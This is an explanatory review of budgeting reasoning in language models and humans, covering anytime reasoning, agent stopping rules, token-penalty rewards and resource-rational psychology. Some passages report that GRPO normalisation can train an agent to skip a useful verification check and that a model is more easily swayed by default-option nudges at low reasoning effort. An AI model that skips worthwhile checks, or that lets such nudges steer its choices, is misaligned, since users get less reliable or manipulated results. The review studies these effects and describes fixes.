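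Unfinished reasoning may still be useful. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) measures this on planning, mathematics and science tasks by cutting the reasoning off at fixed points and asking the model for an answer at each. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced Qwen3.5-4B to answer after 4,000 tokens, its accuracy rose by 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by only 8.9 on AIME. Each GPQA-Diamond question has four options, so guessing could account for up to 25 points of the gain on that test.

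A different model may make better use of the partial reasoning. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) passed it to Jev, a decision model that chooses among given options without writing any reasoning. When the original model's reasoning was limited to 1,500 tokens, Jev's answers were 4.1 points more accurate than that model's forced answers, averaged over seven models and five multiple-choice benchmarks. The difference was 8.6 points on questions where the reasoning had been cut short.

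Monitoring is also possible if the software has some sign of progress. *EntroCut* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are, to decide when the model has reasoned enough. The model can then do some further work while writing its answer, in case it stopped reasoning too early.

### Training for useful partial reasoning

Developers can also train a model to have a good answer sooner. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't reveal which parts of the reasoning helped. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits this point to Qu and colleagues' 2025 work on meta reinforcement fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues cut off each piece of reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, had the model write a short answer at each cutoff, and scored those answers. Their reward was a weighted average of the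 four scores.

If the weights are equal and the model's reasoning supports the right answer from 3,000 tokens onward, the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the reward is 0.75. If the reasoning supports the right answer only after 7,000 tokens, the reward is 0.25. An ordinary reward for correctness would be 1 in both cases. This training therefore penalizes delay in reaching the right answer, but not reasoning after that point. A model that reaches the answer at 3,000 tokens loses no reward by spending another 5,000 checking it, unless the check leads it to change to a wrong answer. A per-token penalty would lower the reward for those 5,000 tokens even if the answer stayed right.

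Budget-relative policy optimisation then assigns credit to tokens by comparing the scores still to come with a baseline. Early in the reasoning, this baseline is mostly the average for other attempts at the same question. Later it depends more on the current attempt's earlier scores. In the example with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1, suppose the baseline uses only the attempt's own earlier scores, each with half the weight of the one after it. The tokens between 2,000 and 4,000, where the answer appears, get a credit of 0.75. Those in the next two stretches get about 0.17 and 0.04, because the answer was already right.

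Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. It beat a model trained with GRPO at every thinking budget they tested, up to 8,000 tokens. However, a version they rewarded only at the full 8,000 tokens also beat GRPO at every budget, so part of the improvement came from other changes to the training. The reward for partial reasoning helped most at small budgets. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) objects that the method trains thinking and answering separately, so what the model learns about writing answers can't improve its reasoning. It proposes changing the mix of budgets during training.

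Most training instead uses one fixed cap and gives no reward to an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that training this way changes the model's performance profile. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems that Qwen3.5-4B solved before and after training with a cap of 8,000 tokens.

| Token limit at test time | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
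| 4,000 | 0.3 | 22.7 |
| 8,000 | 9.2 | 50.4 |
| 16,000 | 34.2 | 56.5 |
| 32,000 | 65.4 | 56.5 |
| 64,000 | 78.8 | 56.5 |

The trained model is far better at short limits and far worse at long ones. It seldom uses the extra tokens that a long limit allows, and making it use them doesn't help much. When Zavidnyi and colleagues repeatedly removed the final answer of a model trained with a 4,000-token cap and told it to continue, its AIME accuracy at the 64,000-token limit didn't change. The loss of accuracy at long limits was much smaller on tasks where the original model had been overthinking. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model trained with the 8,000-token cap wrote about 8,300 tokens on average instead of 38,300, and its accuracy at the longest limit was only 1 point lower.

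A developer who puts no price on tokens but caps them tightly during training may still teach the model to think less, and the user can't undo this by allowing more time. Forcing an answer from unfinished attempts during training largely prevented the effect but removed most of the gain at 8,000 tokens. No variant that Zavidnyi and colleagues tried kept both the gain at short limits and the original accuracy at long ones.

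### When should a coding agent stop?

A coding agent is closer to an anytime algorithm, because its current patch is always available as an answer. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how that answer changes during a run. They recovered the patch after each command in about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They scored each patch with tests the agents never saw and added up the token cost to that point. A rule that only ends a run early doesn't change what the agent did before that point, so they could try many rules on the same recorded runs.

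The main model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, typically ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, mostly to run further tests, write new test scripts and clean up. With mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that connects a model to a command line, this extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of them, the agent submitted the patch it had before the extra work.

Yang and colleagues compared stopping at the first passing test run with stopping once the tests had passed twice on the same patch. Stopping at the first pass saved 24–31% of the cost but lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. In a replication on 386 new runs, waiting for two passes saved 22.8% and lowered the share solved by 1.0 point. They had decided in advance to accept a rule only if they could rule out a loss of more than 2 points, and the data weren't precise enough to do so.

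The effect on quality depends on three numbers:

change in tasks solved = −(share of runs stopped) × (share of those where the patch would have changed) × (net repairs per change)

With SWE-agent, a more elaborate program, the same model went on to change its patch in 40% of the runs that the twice-passed rule would have stopped, compared with 10% for mini-SWE-agent. Each change was about equally useful with either program, so the rule lowered the share of tasks solved by 2.8 points with SWE-agent and only 0.3 with mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, and stopping early raised the share of tasks solved by 0.9 points. For Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.7-Flash and two Gemma 4 models, the rules hardly ever applied, because the detection method found passing tests in at most 6% of runs. Some of these models may have used custom checks that the method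 missed.

The agent's own tests are also an imperfect sign of quality. In about 30% of the runs where they passed, the hidden tests failed. A stopping rule with perfect knowledge of the hidden results could have saved 75% of the cost for Qwen3.6-27B with mini-SWE-agent. Nearly half of that saving would have come from abandoning runs that never succeeded, but a real agent can't reliably recognise those runs.

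When Yang and colleagues asked the model at the first passing test whether to submit, it agreed in only 6–7% of cases, although 61–72% of the patches it kept working on were already correct. They got better results by fine-tuning the model on its own runs, cut off at the point where the tests had passed twice. The new model spent 30% less on unseen tasks and solved 1.2 percentage points fewer of them. This training taught the model to stop on particular evidence, without putting a price on tokens. When they placed the stopping points at random instead, the model gave up early and solved only 2.2% of tasks. These results come from open models with extended thinking turned off where possible, so stronger models that reason at length may behave differently.

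### What a deadline does to the value of thinking

The stopping rule above assumes that each second of delay reduces an answer's value by the same amount. With a hard deadline, an answer may keep its full value until the deadline and lose all of it afterward. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, studied this in simulated laboratories, where a model decides whether to accept or reject a sample, and the system rejects the sample if the model answers late.

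Multiplying the share of answers that arrive in time by the average value of an answer overestimates the benefit of thinking if the model is slowest on the cases where its answer matters most. Suppose half the answers arrive in time and the average answer is worth 0.2 more than automatic rejection. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But if the answers that arrive in time are worth only 0.05 more than rejection, and the late ones would have been worth 0.35 more, the actual benefit is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

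Barazandeh and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude Haiku 5.5. On 1,200 decisions with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the answers from its thinking mode arrived in time. These were worth 0.05 on average, and the late ones 0.25. Nearly all the on-time answers used no thinking tokens. The simple estimate of the thinking mode's value was 0.073 per decision, but the actual value was 0.023. Comparing similar decisions reduced the estimate to 0.047, still twice the actual value. A repeat with 300 new decisions again showed that the simple method overstated thinking's advantage over the fast mode, but it didn't settle which mode was better. The long answers may have been worth more partly because they dealt with different cases, so these figures don't measure how much the thinking itself contributed.

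A constant price per token is a poor substitute for such a deadline because it discourages thinking that would have finished in time and may still allow thinking that finishes too late. Server load also changes how many tokens fit before a deadline. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests on one processor from 8 to 56, total output tripled, but the share of another model's answers with thinking that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

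They also tested requesting a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time, then using the thinking answer if it arrives before the deadline and otherwise the fast one. In a replay of recorded answers, this did slightly better than the better single mode at each deadline, by an average of 0.0077 per decision, but at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. A live trial was too small to confirm the gain.

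## How people ration their own thinking

People also have to decide when to stop thinking, and psychologists have measured how well they do it. Much of this work rests on resource rationality, the view that a mind is rational if it makes the best use of its limited time and computing power. This view adapts bounded optimality, the standard that Russell and Subramanian set for programs. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum were among those who applied that standard to human thought in 2015, and *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) sets out a method for doing so.

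### From a task to a prediction

The method has five steps. The researcher states the problem that some mental ability solves, lists the operations the mind could use and what each one costs, and works out which strategy strikes the best balance. The researcher then compares that strategy with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ. The best strategy is

h* = the strategy h, among those the brain can carry out, with the highest E[u(result)] − E[cost(h)]

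where u(result) is the value of the decision that h leads to. The cost covers time and mental resources such as attention, valued at what the person could otherwise have done with them. This is the same balance as in the value of computation, but for a whole strategy instead of a single step. People needn't solve the equation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have mostly solved it in advance, so that a person can follow a simple rule, much as a trained agent follows a learned habit.

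Resource rationality is easy to confuse with satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon described in the 1950s. A person who satisfices takes the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to win at least $5 may accept the second of seven gambles without looking at the other five, because it always pays more than $5. By itself, this rule does not determine what counts as good enough.

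Resource-rational analysis derives the threshold for stopping a search from how much each look takes away from the payoff. Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and each look subtracts c. If the best option so far is worth t, another look improves on it by (1 − t)²/2 on average. The person should stop once this gain is no larger than c, which happens when t reaches 1 − √(2c). That threshold is 0.8 if c is 0.02 and 0.6 if c is 0.08. Satisficing is the best strategy under these assumptions, but a different strategy would be best under others.

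The analysis can also find strategies that nobody had thought of. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer search for the best way to choose among bets whose payoffs stay hidden until the player clicks on them. The search found that when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the rest, the player should check only what each bet pays for that outcome and choose the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy specifically in the kind of problem where it works best.

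### Deciding from a few samples

*One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) asks how long people should think before choosing between two options. It treats thinking as sampling. For each sample, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel imagines one way the traffic might be and notes which route would be faster. The driver imagines likely traffic patterns more often than unlikely ones. More samples make the choice more reliable but delay every later decision.

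In a simple version, each sample points to the right option with probability 0.7, and the person goes with the majority. A right choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. The last two columns show the average reward per unit of time, where one unit is the time it takes to draw one sample.

| Samples | Chance of being right | Reward rate if acting takes 10 units | Reward rate if acting takes 20 units |
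|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.056 | 0.033 |

With one sample and an action that takes 10 units, for example, the person earns 0.7 every 11 units, or 0.064 per unit. One sample is best in that case, but three are best if acting takes 20 units. The best number also depends on the penalty for mistakes. If a wrong choice loses 1 instead of earning nothing, five samples are best even when acting takes only 10 units.

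In Vul and colleagues' own model, extra thought helps less, because the samples come from beliefs that are themselves uncertain. If the driver's evidence makes the bridge 70% likely to be faster, even a driver with unlimited time to think will be right only 70% of the time. A driver who takes one sample picks the bridge with probability 0.7, and so is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Taking three samples raises this to only 0.61.

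Averaging over all strengths of belief, they found that a single sample is best whenever acting takes less than 10 times as long as sampling, even if a mistake loses as much as a right choice earns. If mistakes lose nothing, guessing without sampling is better unless acting takes at least twice as long as sampling. They suggest a ratio near 10 is reasonable for laboratory tasks, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

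People often choose as if from one sample. If one lever pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, a person should always pull the first, but many people pull it about 70% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 studies of it and estimated how many samples would explain people's choices. The estimate rose with the amount of money at stake (r = 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). The studies differed in other ways, and nobody observed the samples directly, but the pattern fits the idea that people think more when more is at stake.

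### Rare disasters

A person who considers only one or two possibilities will nearly always miss a rare disaster. Vul and colleagues recognise this problem, but their model avoids it by treating every mistake as equally bad. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu give the example of Russian roulette in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. The player survives with probability 5/6, so someone who imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability needs 51 samples to be 99.99% sure of considering death. The same person would need almost 700,000 samples to have even a 50% chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster, such as a fatal crash on a single motorcycle ride.

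They propose that people instead imagine outcomes in proportion to probability times importance:

chance of imagining outcome o ∝ p(o) × |u(o)|

Suppose an action gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its size gives 0.99 and 10, so the loss comes to mind first about 91% of the time instead of 1%. When the person combines several samples, each counts in inverse proportion to its importance, which partly corrects the exaggeration. The person still overrates the danger, but this bias is worth having because it leads to better decisions from very few samples, and in Russian roulette one sample is enough.

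To test this, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. The more extreme people judged an event to be, the more they overestimated its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events). They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated moving house by 52%. Economical thinking may not explain all of this. Earlier research had linked overestimation to media coverage, and the media report murders more than house moves.

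The bias doesn't fully protect people either. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learned the odds from experience chose as if rare events were less common than they really were. The effect was weaker when the rare event was also extreme, but rarity had considerably more influence than extremity.

### Planning and mental effort

Thinking is usually invisible, so one series of online experiments made people click to look ahead. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web, three steps at a time, and each place it landed added or subtracted 5 or 10 points. They could click on a place to reveal its value before moving, but each click made them wait three seconds. The researchers then calculated the best clicking strategy, given a fixed penalty per click.

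The 95 participants in the first experiment earned 0.92 points per round less than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random. They also adapted to where large rewards and losses could occur. When these could occur only at the far end of each path, participants tended to follow one path to its end before trying another. When these could occur only at the first step, participants compared the first steps. A myopic model predicted their behaviour poorly.

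When participants could click anywhere in the web, and large values were equally likely everywhere, they also worked forward from the start in 92.4% of clicks, compared with 75.5% for the best policy. This did them little harm in that experiment. Lieder and Griffiths report worse results from earlier planning research, in which people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time but agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

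The same tendency appears outside the laboratory. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane et al., 2025) analysed more than 12 million games and found that players thought for longer in positions where further computation would improve their move more. This relationship was stronger among better players.

Some thinking is tiring as well as slow. The neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav and colleagues explain how hard people concentrate by the "expected value of control", which is the expected payoff from a level of mental effort minus the cost of that effort. Suppose concentrating harder raises a proofreader's chance of catching an error from 80% to 90%, and the extra effort has a cost of 0.3. If catching the error is worth 5, the gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the effort is worthwhile. If it is worth 2, the gain is only 0.2 and the effort is not worthwhile.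 Lieder and Griffiths treat this account as a case of resource rationality, and think the same approach can explain why self-control sometimes lapses.

### Can any mistake be explained as thrift?

The main objection to resource rationality is that nobody can observe how burdensome the proofreader finds the effort. A researcher who can choose how burdensome to assume it is after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal. For example, the researcher can explain why people think too little by assuming that they find thinking burdensome, and why they ignore free information by assuming the same about attention. Revising the assumptions when a prediction fails is even the fifth step of the method.

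The best reply is to fix or measure the cost independently. Russek and colleagues calculated what a second of thought costs a chess player in practice, and a simple model based on that cost reproduced the broad features of the players' behaviour. In a doctoral dissertation, Felso ran an experiment that varied people's planning costs and inferred each person's costs from their clicks.

Testing a model on new behaviour also limits how far it can be adjusted to fit the results. In the spider experiments, the researchers fitted each model to some of a person's rounds and tested it on the others. The model of the best policy had one main adjustable number, the cost of a click, while the rival rules of thumb had between three and nine. The best-policy model predicted the group's behaviour better overall, but it was the best fit for only slightly more individuals than a simple rule of exploring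 the most promising path (45 people versus 41).

Another objection is that some human errors waste effort instead of saving it. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and earn money for each correct answer. People gather too much evidence and would earn more if they answered sooner. A defender can reply that people's habits suit a world where mistakes matter more than in a laboratory. That may be true, but unless someone tests it separately, it makes the theory harder to disprove.

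Lieder and Griffiths concede that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present resource-rational analysis as a tool for building models, not a finished theory of the mind. There is stronger evidence that people adjust their thinking to stakes and circumstances than that they adjust it by the right amount. A developer who wants to copy human habits therefore can't safely assume that those habits are close to optimal.

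### Do reasoning models find the same problems hard?

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues found that people took longer on problems for which language models wrote more reasoning tokens, both within a type of task and between types. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that their correlations for seven tasks, including arithmetic and formal logic, ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. It also notes that such correlations don't show that people and models reason in the same way.

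Part of the match between human response time and model token counts could come from reading, since long questions take both people and models longer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) checked this on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Problem length correlated strongly with human response time (0.67), but human time and model tokens remained correlated after the researchers controlled for length.

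A model's token counts can correlate highly with people's thinking times even if the model rations its thinking badly. If people take 2, 4 and 8 seconds on three problems, and a model writes 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the correlation is perfect, even if 100 tokens would have been enough for the easiest problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models tend to write far too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones.

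People and models also differ when they face the same problem repeatedly. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared right and wrong answers to the same question and found that models wrote more tokens when they got it wrong, while people spent less time. A hurried answer is therefore a warning sign in a person, while an unusually long answer may be one in a model. The model may have kept going because it was stuck, so stopping it sooner wouldn't necessarily have given the right answer.

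Asking a model for more effort doesn't make it ration its thinking more like a person. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two open models at three effort settings and found that the setting didn't change how closely the length of the models' reasoning tracked human response times.

### What carries over to an AI agent

Some of the human results depend only on the trade-off between the benefits of thinking and the resources it uses, so they should hold for an agent too. Brief thought is often enough for a low-stakes choice, and the right amount rises with the stakes. What the agent thinks about matters as well as how long it thinks. An agent that can take only one more reasoning step before changing a billing system may do best to consider the worst thing the change could do, even if that is unlikely. A charge per token gives the agent no reason to prefer that step to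 any other of the same length.

The amounts of deliberation that suit people don't carry over to models, because a person and a model can need very different amounts to be equally reliable. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested how much the presentation of options, such as marking one as the default, sways a model's choices. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, needed extra reasoning to resist such influences as well as people do. When there was a default option, its decisions cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort. A developer who allowed the model only as much deliberation as seems natural for a person might make it easier to manipulate.

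In arguing for quick decisions, Vul and colleagues also assume that a mind can make only one decision at a time. With enough processors, a developer can run many copies of an agent at once, so longer thought on one task need not delay another. The remaining drawbacks are the money spent on computing and the time the user waits.

The price of human thought also has different sources. Biology sets part of it, since brain cells work at a limited speed and need energy. The rest is mostly the person's own lost time, so it adjusts when circumstances change, without anyone having to set it. In the table above, a moment spent thinking delays all later earnings, so with each sample the person effectively gives up the best available reward rate, which is about 0.064 when acting takes 10 units and 0.034 when it takes 20.

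Someone has to set an agent's price per sample, and that person may not know how much a mistake will harm the user. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts 0.06 for each sample. If samples are right 70% of the time, the agent does best by taking one. If a wrong answer loses the user 10, it would be worth taking fifteen at the same price, but training will still favour one unless the reward includes that loss.

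## Training models to pay for reasoning tokens

The value of computation can serve directly as a training reward for a language model. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, took questions with known right answers and had a model write some reasoning before answering. For a question x, a right answer y and reasoning z, they scored the reasoning as

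reward = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × (tokens in z)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the right answer without reasoning, and π(y | z, x) is the probability after writing the reasoning z. The difference between their logarithms measures how much the reasoning helped, like E[U(b′)] − U(b) in the VOC formula. γ is the penalty per token.

Suppose the penalty per token, γ, is 0.01 and the model writes 100 tokens, for a total penalty of 1. If those tokens raise the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain in log probability is log 4, or about 1.39, and the reward is 0.39. On an easier question, where 100 tokens raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.99, the gain is only 0.10 and the reward is −0.90. The same penalty per token therefore favours reasoning on the first question but not the second, without anyone labelling the questions as hard or easy.

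This reward only approximates VOC. VOC is the gain the agent expects before it computes, while this reward measures the gain afterwards, against an answer key. The logarithm also gives the same reward for a rise from 1% to 10% as for a rise from 10% to 100%, although the second adds ten times as many right answers.

Training repeated a cycle five times. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the software subtracted their average reward from each one's reward. It then discarded the pieces that scored below average and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The term log π(y | x) is the same for all four pieces, so subtracting the average cancels it. The cycle therefore selects the better pieces of reasoning without testing whether any of them was worth writing.

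De Sabbata and colleagues compared the result with STaR, an older method that uses a similar cycle and keeps any reasoning that leads to a right answer. With Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, their method reduced the average output from 223 tokens to 171, and a rescaled accuracy score rose from 47.4% to 50.1%. With Llama-3.1-8B, output fell from 215 tokens to 146 and the score rose from 61.9% to 63.5%. The reduction in tokens is the clearer result because the confidence intervals for accuracy overlap for both models.

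They also checked whether the models had learned to reason selectively or just to reason less. The 3B model wrote 50% fewer tokens on questions it could answer without reasoning than on the others, compared with 34% fewer under STaR. For the 8B model, the figure was 36% under both methods, so only the 3B model became more selective than under STaR.

The reward requires a known right answer for each question during training, but not once the model is in use. This requirement suits arithmetic better than programming, where many patches may fix the same bug and the probability of writing one particular patch means little.

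### How developers write the price

Most later designs need only a program that marks an answer right or wrong. The simplest subtracts a flat amount for each token:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × tokens

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, describe this as a conventional approach. Its weakness is that it also penalizes failed attempts. If β is 0.00005, an attempt of 10,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of solving a hard problem at that length has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it does better to guess immediately. Giving up is right if β reflects what the tokens and the answer are worth. If the developer chose β to reduce unnecessary reasoning on easy questions, the model learns to abandon hard ones without good reason.

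Many developers therefore charge only for correct answers. Arora and Zanette proposed such a reward in 2025, and *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) builds on it:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) ÷ standard deviation))

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct rollouts for the same question, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A wrong answer gets no reward at any length, so the model gains nothing by failing quickly. *HMPO* (2026) is stricter and also gives no reward to correct answers that exceed a budget of b tokens. Within the budget, a correct answer of n tokens gets a reward of min(1, cos(πn/2b) + λ), which falls as n approaches b. If λ is 0.2, a correct answer gets 0.91 when it uses half the budget and 0.36 when it uses nine-tenths.

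Another approach lowers the price on hard problems. A method called ALP, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares with several others, scales the penalty to the model's accuracy on each problem. In outline, a problem that the model solves in one of eight rollouts carries an eighth of the full price. Xiaomi does something similar for the open model in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), but with a threshold. If the share of successful rollouts for a task is above the threshold, each successful rollout loses

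X × [clip((ℓ/ℓ* − 1 − δ) ÷ (s − δ), 0, 1)]^γ

where ℓ is its length and ℓ* is a reference length taken from the successful rollouts for that task. X is the largest possible deduction, δ is the excess that Xiaomi tolerates, s is the excess at which the deduction reaches X, and clip keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. The exponent γ makes small excesses cheaper. Suppose X is 0.2, δ is 0, s and γ are 1, and the reference length is 10,000 tokens. A successful rollout of 15,000 tokens then loses 0.1, and one of 20,000 or more loses 0.2. Below the threshold, tokens are free, which leaves the model room to explore tasks it can't yet solve reliably.

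The user can also choose the length. As *Thinking Without Words* (2026) notes, Aggarwal and Welleck trained models in 2025 to keep to a length that the user specifies. Their method, L1, puts the target in the prompt. A simple reward for this purpose is

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target − tokens|

Training penalizes an answer equally for falling short of the target length or exceeding it by the same amount, so the user has to judge how much reasoning the problem needs.

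Developers in 2026 more often put an effort level in the prompt and let the price depend on it. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training an open-weight model with a number b from 1 to 100 in its instructions. The deduction for a response of ℓ reasoning tokens is

min{C, k(b) × ℓ/L}, where k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

L is a reference length, C caps the deduction, and k₀ is the price at b_min, the lowest effort used in training. Raising b by τ divides the price by about 2.7. DeepSeek chose this shape using the stopping rule for anytime algorithms. If the benefit of further tokens shrinks exponentially, equal steps in effort add equal numbers of tokens. In the earlier example with q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10), each halving of the price likewise adds about 7 seconds to the best stopping time. DeepSeek compares responses only with others at the same effort level,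 so long high-effort answers aren't measured against short low-effort ones. Once the deduction reaches C, further tokens don't increase it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an effort setting that determines a token limit for each rollout. A rollout that reaches the limit earns no reward for correctness. A linear length penalty also favours the shorter of two equally correct solutions.

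A developer can also train a model to decide whether to reason at all, for example by adding a bonus, δ, for answering immediately. The model then maximizes its expected reward by reasoning only when that would raise its chance of being right by more than δ. With a bonus of 0.05, it should answer immediately if it would be right 97% of the time without reasoning, but reason if that would raise its accuracy from 60% to 80%. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, list AdaptThink and AdaCoT among the systems that learn when to reason. They also cite evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning often reason even when the user tells them to answer directly, which is a reason to train the choice instead of relying on a prompt.

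Training can make tokens scarce without penalizing their use. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives the model several problems and one shared token budget, such as 5,120 tokens for three problems. If the model uses too many on the first problem, it may have too few left for the third. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calculates the reward lost this way. Suppose a concise model finishes all three problems and a verbose one finishes only two, with equal accuracy on those two. If the concise model has a 60% chance of solving the third, it earns 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2 more reward on average. As with human thought, spending a token on one problem means giving up what the model could otherwise have done with it. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* reports that this method works substantially better than explicit length penalties, and that the model still uses fewer tokens when it gets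 one problem at a time.

### The price that training applies

The size of a token penalty in the reward formula can differ greatly from its effect on the model in training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which can magnify a small penalty a hundredfold.

If a model solves a task in all eight rollouts, but four of them include a check that lowers the reward by 0.01, those four get 0.99 and the other four get 1.00. Subtracting the mean of 0.995 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.005 gives an advantage of −1 to the rollouts with the check and +1 to those without it. If the model solves another task in only four of eight rollouts, with rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. Training therefore discourages the check on the first task as strongly as it discourages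 a wrong answer on the second.

Chang and colleagues note that the price coefficient cancels whenever every rollout in a group is correct. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), if each task has only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards leaves only the sign of the difference between them.

Training discourages the same check far less on tasks where some rollouts fail. If four of the eight rollouts are wrong and two of the four correct ones included the check, the correct rollouts get advantages of about 1.01 without it and 0.99 with it, a gap of 0.02 instead of 2. The effective penalty is therefore largest on tasks the model already solves reliably.

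Dividing by the group's standard deviation can train an agent to skip a check that is worth running. Suppose unchecked answers fail 5% of the time and checked ones never do. The check then adds 0.05 to the reward on average and carries a penalty of 0.01. In a group of eight rollouts, four of them checked, all four unchecked rollouts succeed 81% of the time. In those groups, the checked rollouts get an advantage of −1. In most of the others, a single unchecked rollout fails and the checked ones get about +0.36. Averaged over all groups, the checked rollouts' advantage is −0.74, so training discourages the check even though its average gain is five times its penalty. Without the division, their average advantage would be +0.02 and training would encourage the check.

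Other parts of the training formula also change the penalty for extra tokens. The Arora–Zanette reward measures length in standard deviations. If a question has two correct rollouts and α is 0.2, the longer one receives 0.09 less reward than the shorter, whether they have 300 and 320 tokens or 9,000 and 11,000. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) criticises this feature and proposes a penalty that becomes milder for long answers.

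Standard GRPO also averages the training signal over the tokens of each response. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much as each token in an equally wrong answer of 1,000. This favours long wrong answers over short ones even when the developer has set no penalty or reward for length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that wrong answers became much longer than right ones when a small model was trained this way. Xiaomi instead averages over all the responses to a prompt, to keep length from growing too quickly.

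### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does. In the example with eight correct rollouts, the advantages become +0.005 and −0.005, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 on the half-solved task, so the check again counts for a hundredth of a right answer. Dropping the division seems to sacrifice little accuracy. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model of about a billion parameters scored between 49.7% and 53.7% on school mathematics problems after training with each of four GRPO variants, including Dr. GRPO. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and reliable. Neither experiment deducted reward for checks, so only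 the arithmetic supports the benefit for checking.

Chang and colleagues train with DAPO, which discards groups where every rollout is correct. This prevents the false alarm in the example above, because the model learns about the check only from groups where at least one rollout failed. But it also removes the penalty on tasks the model always solves, where pointless steps are easiest to cut. Xiaomi's threshold does nearly the opposite, penalizing length only where most rollouts succeed.

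Xiaomi also rewards good checking directly on some coding tasks with high success rates. A second model reads each rollout and scores both the solution and the way the agent worked, including whether it gathered evidence and checked the effects of its changes. The final reward is the test result multiplied by both scores. A rollout that skips a useful check can therefore receive a lower reward than one that runs it, even if both pass the tests.

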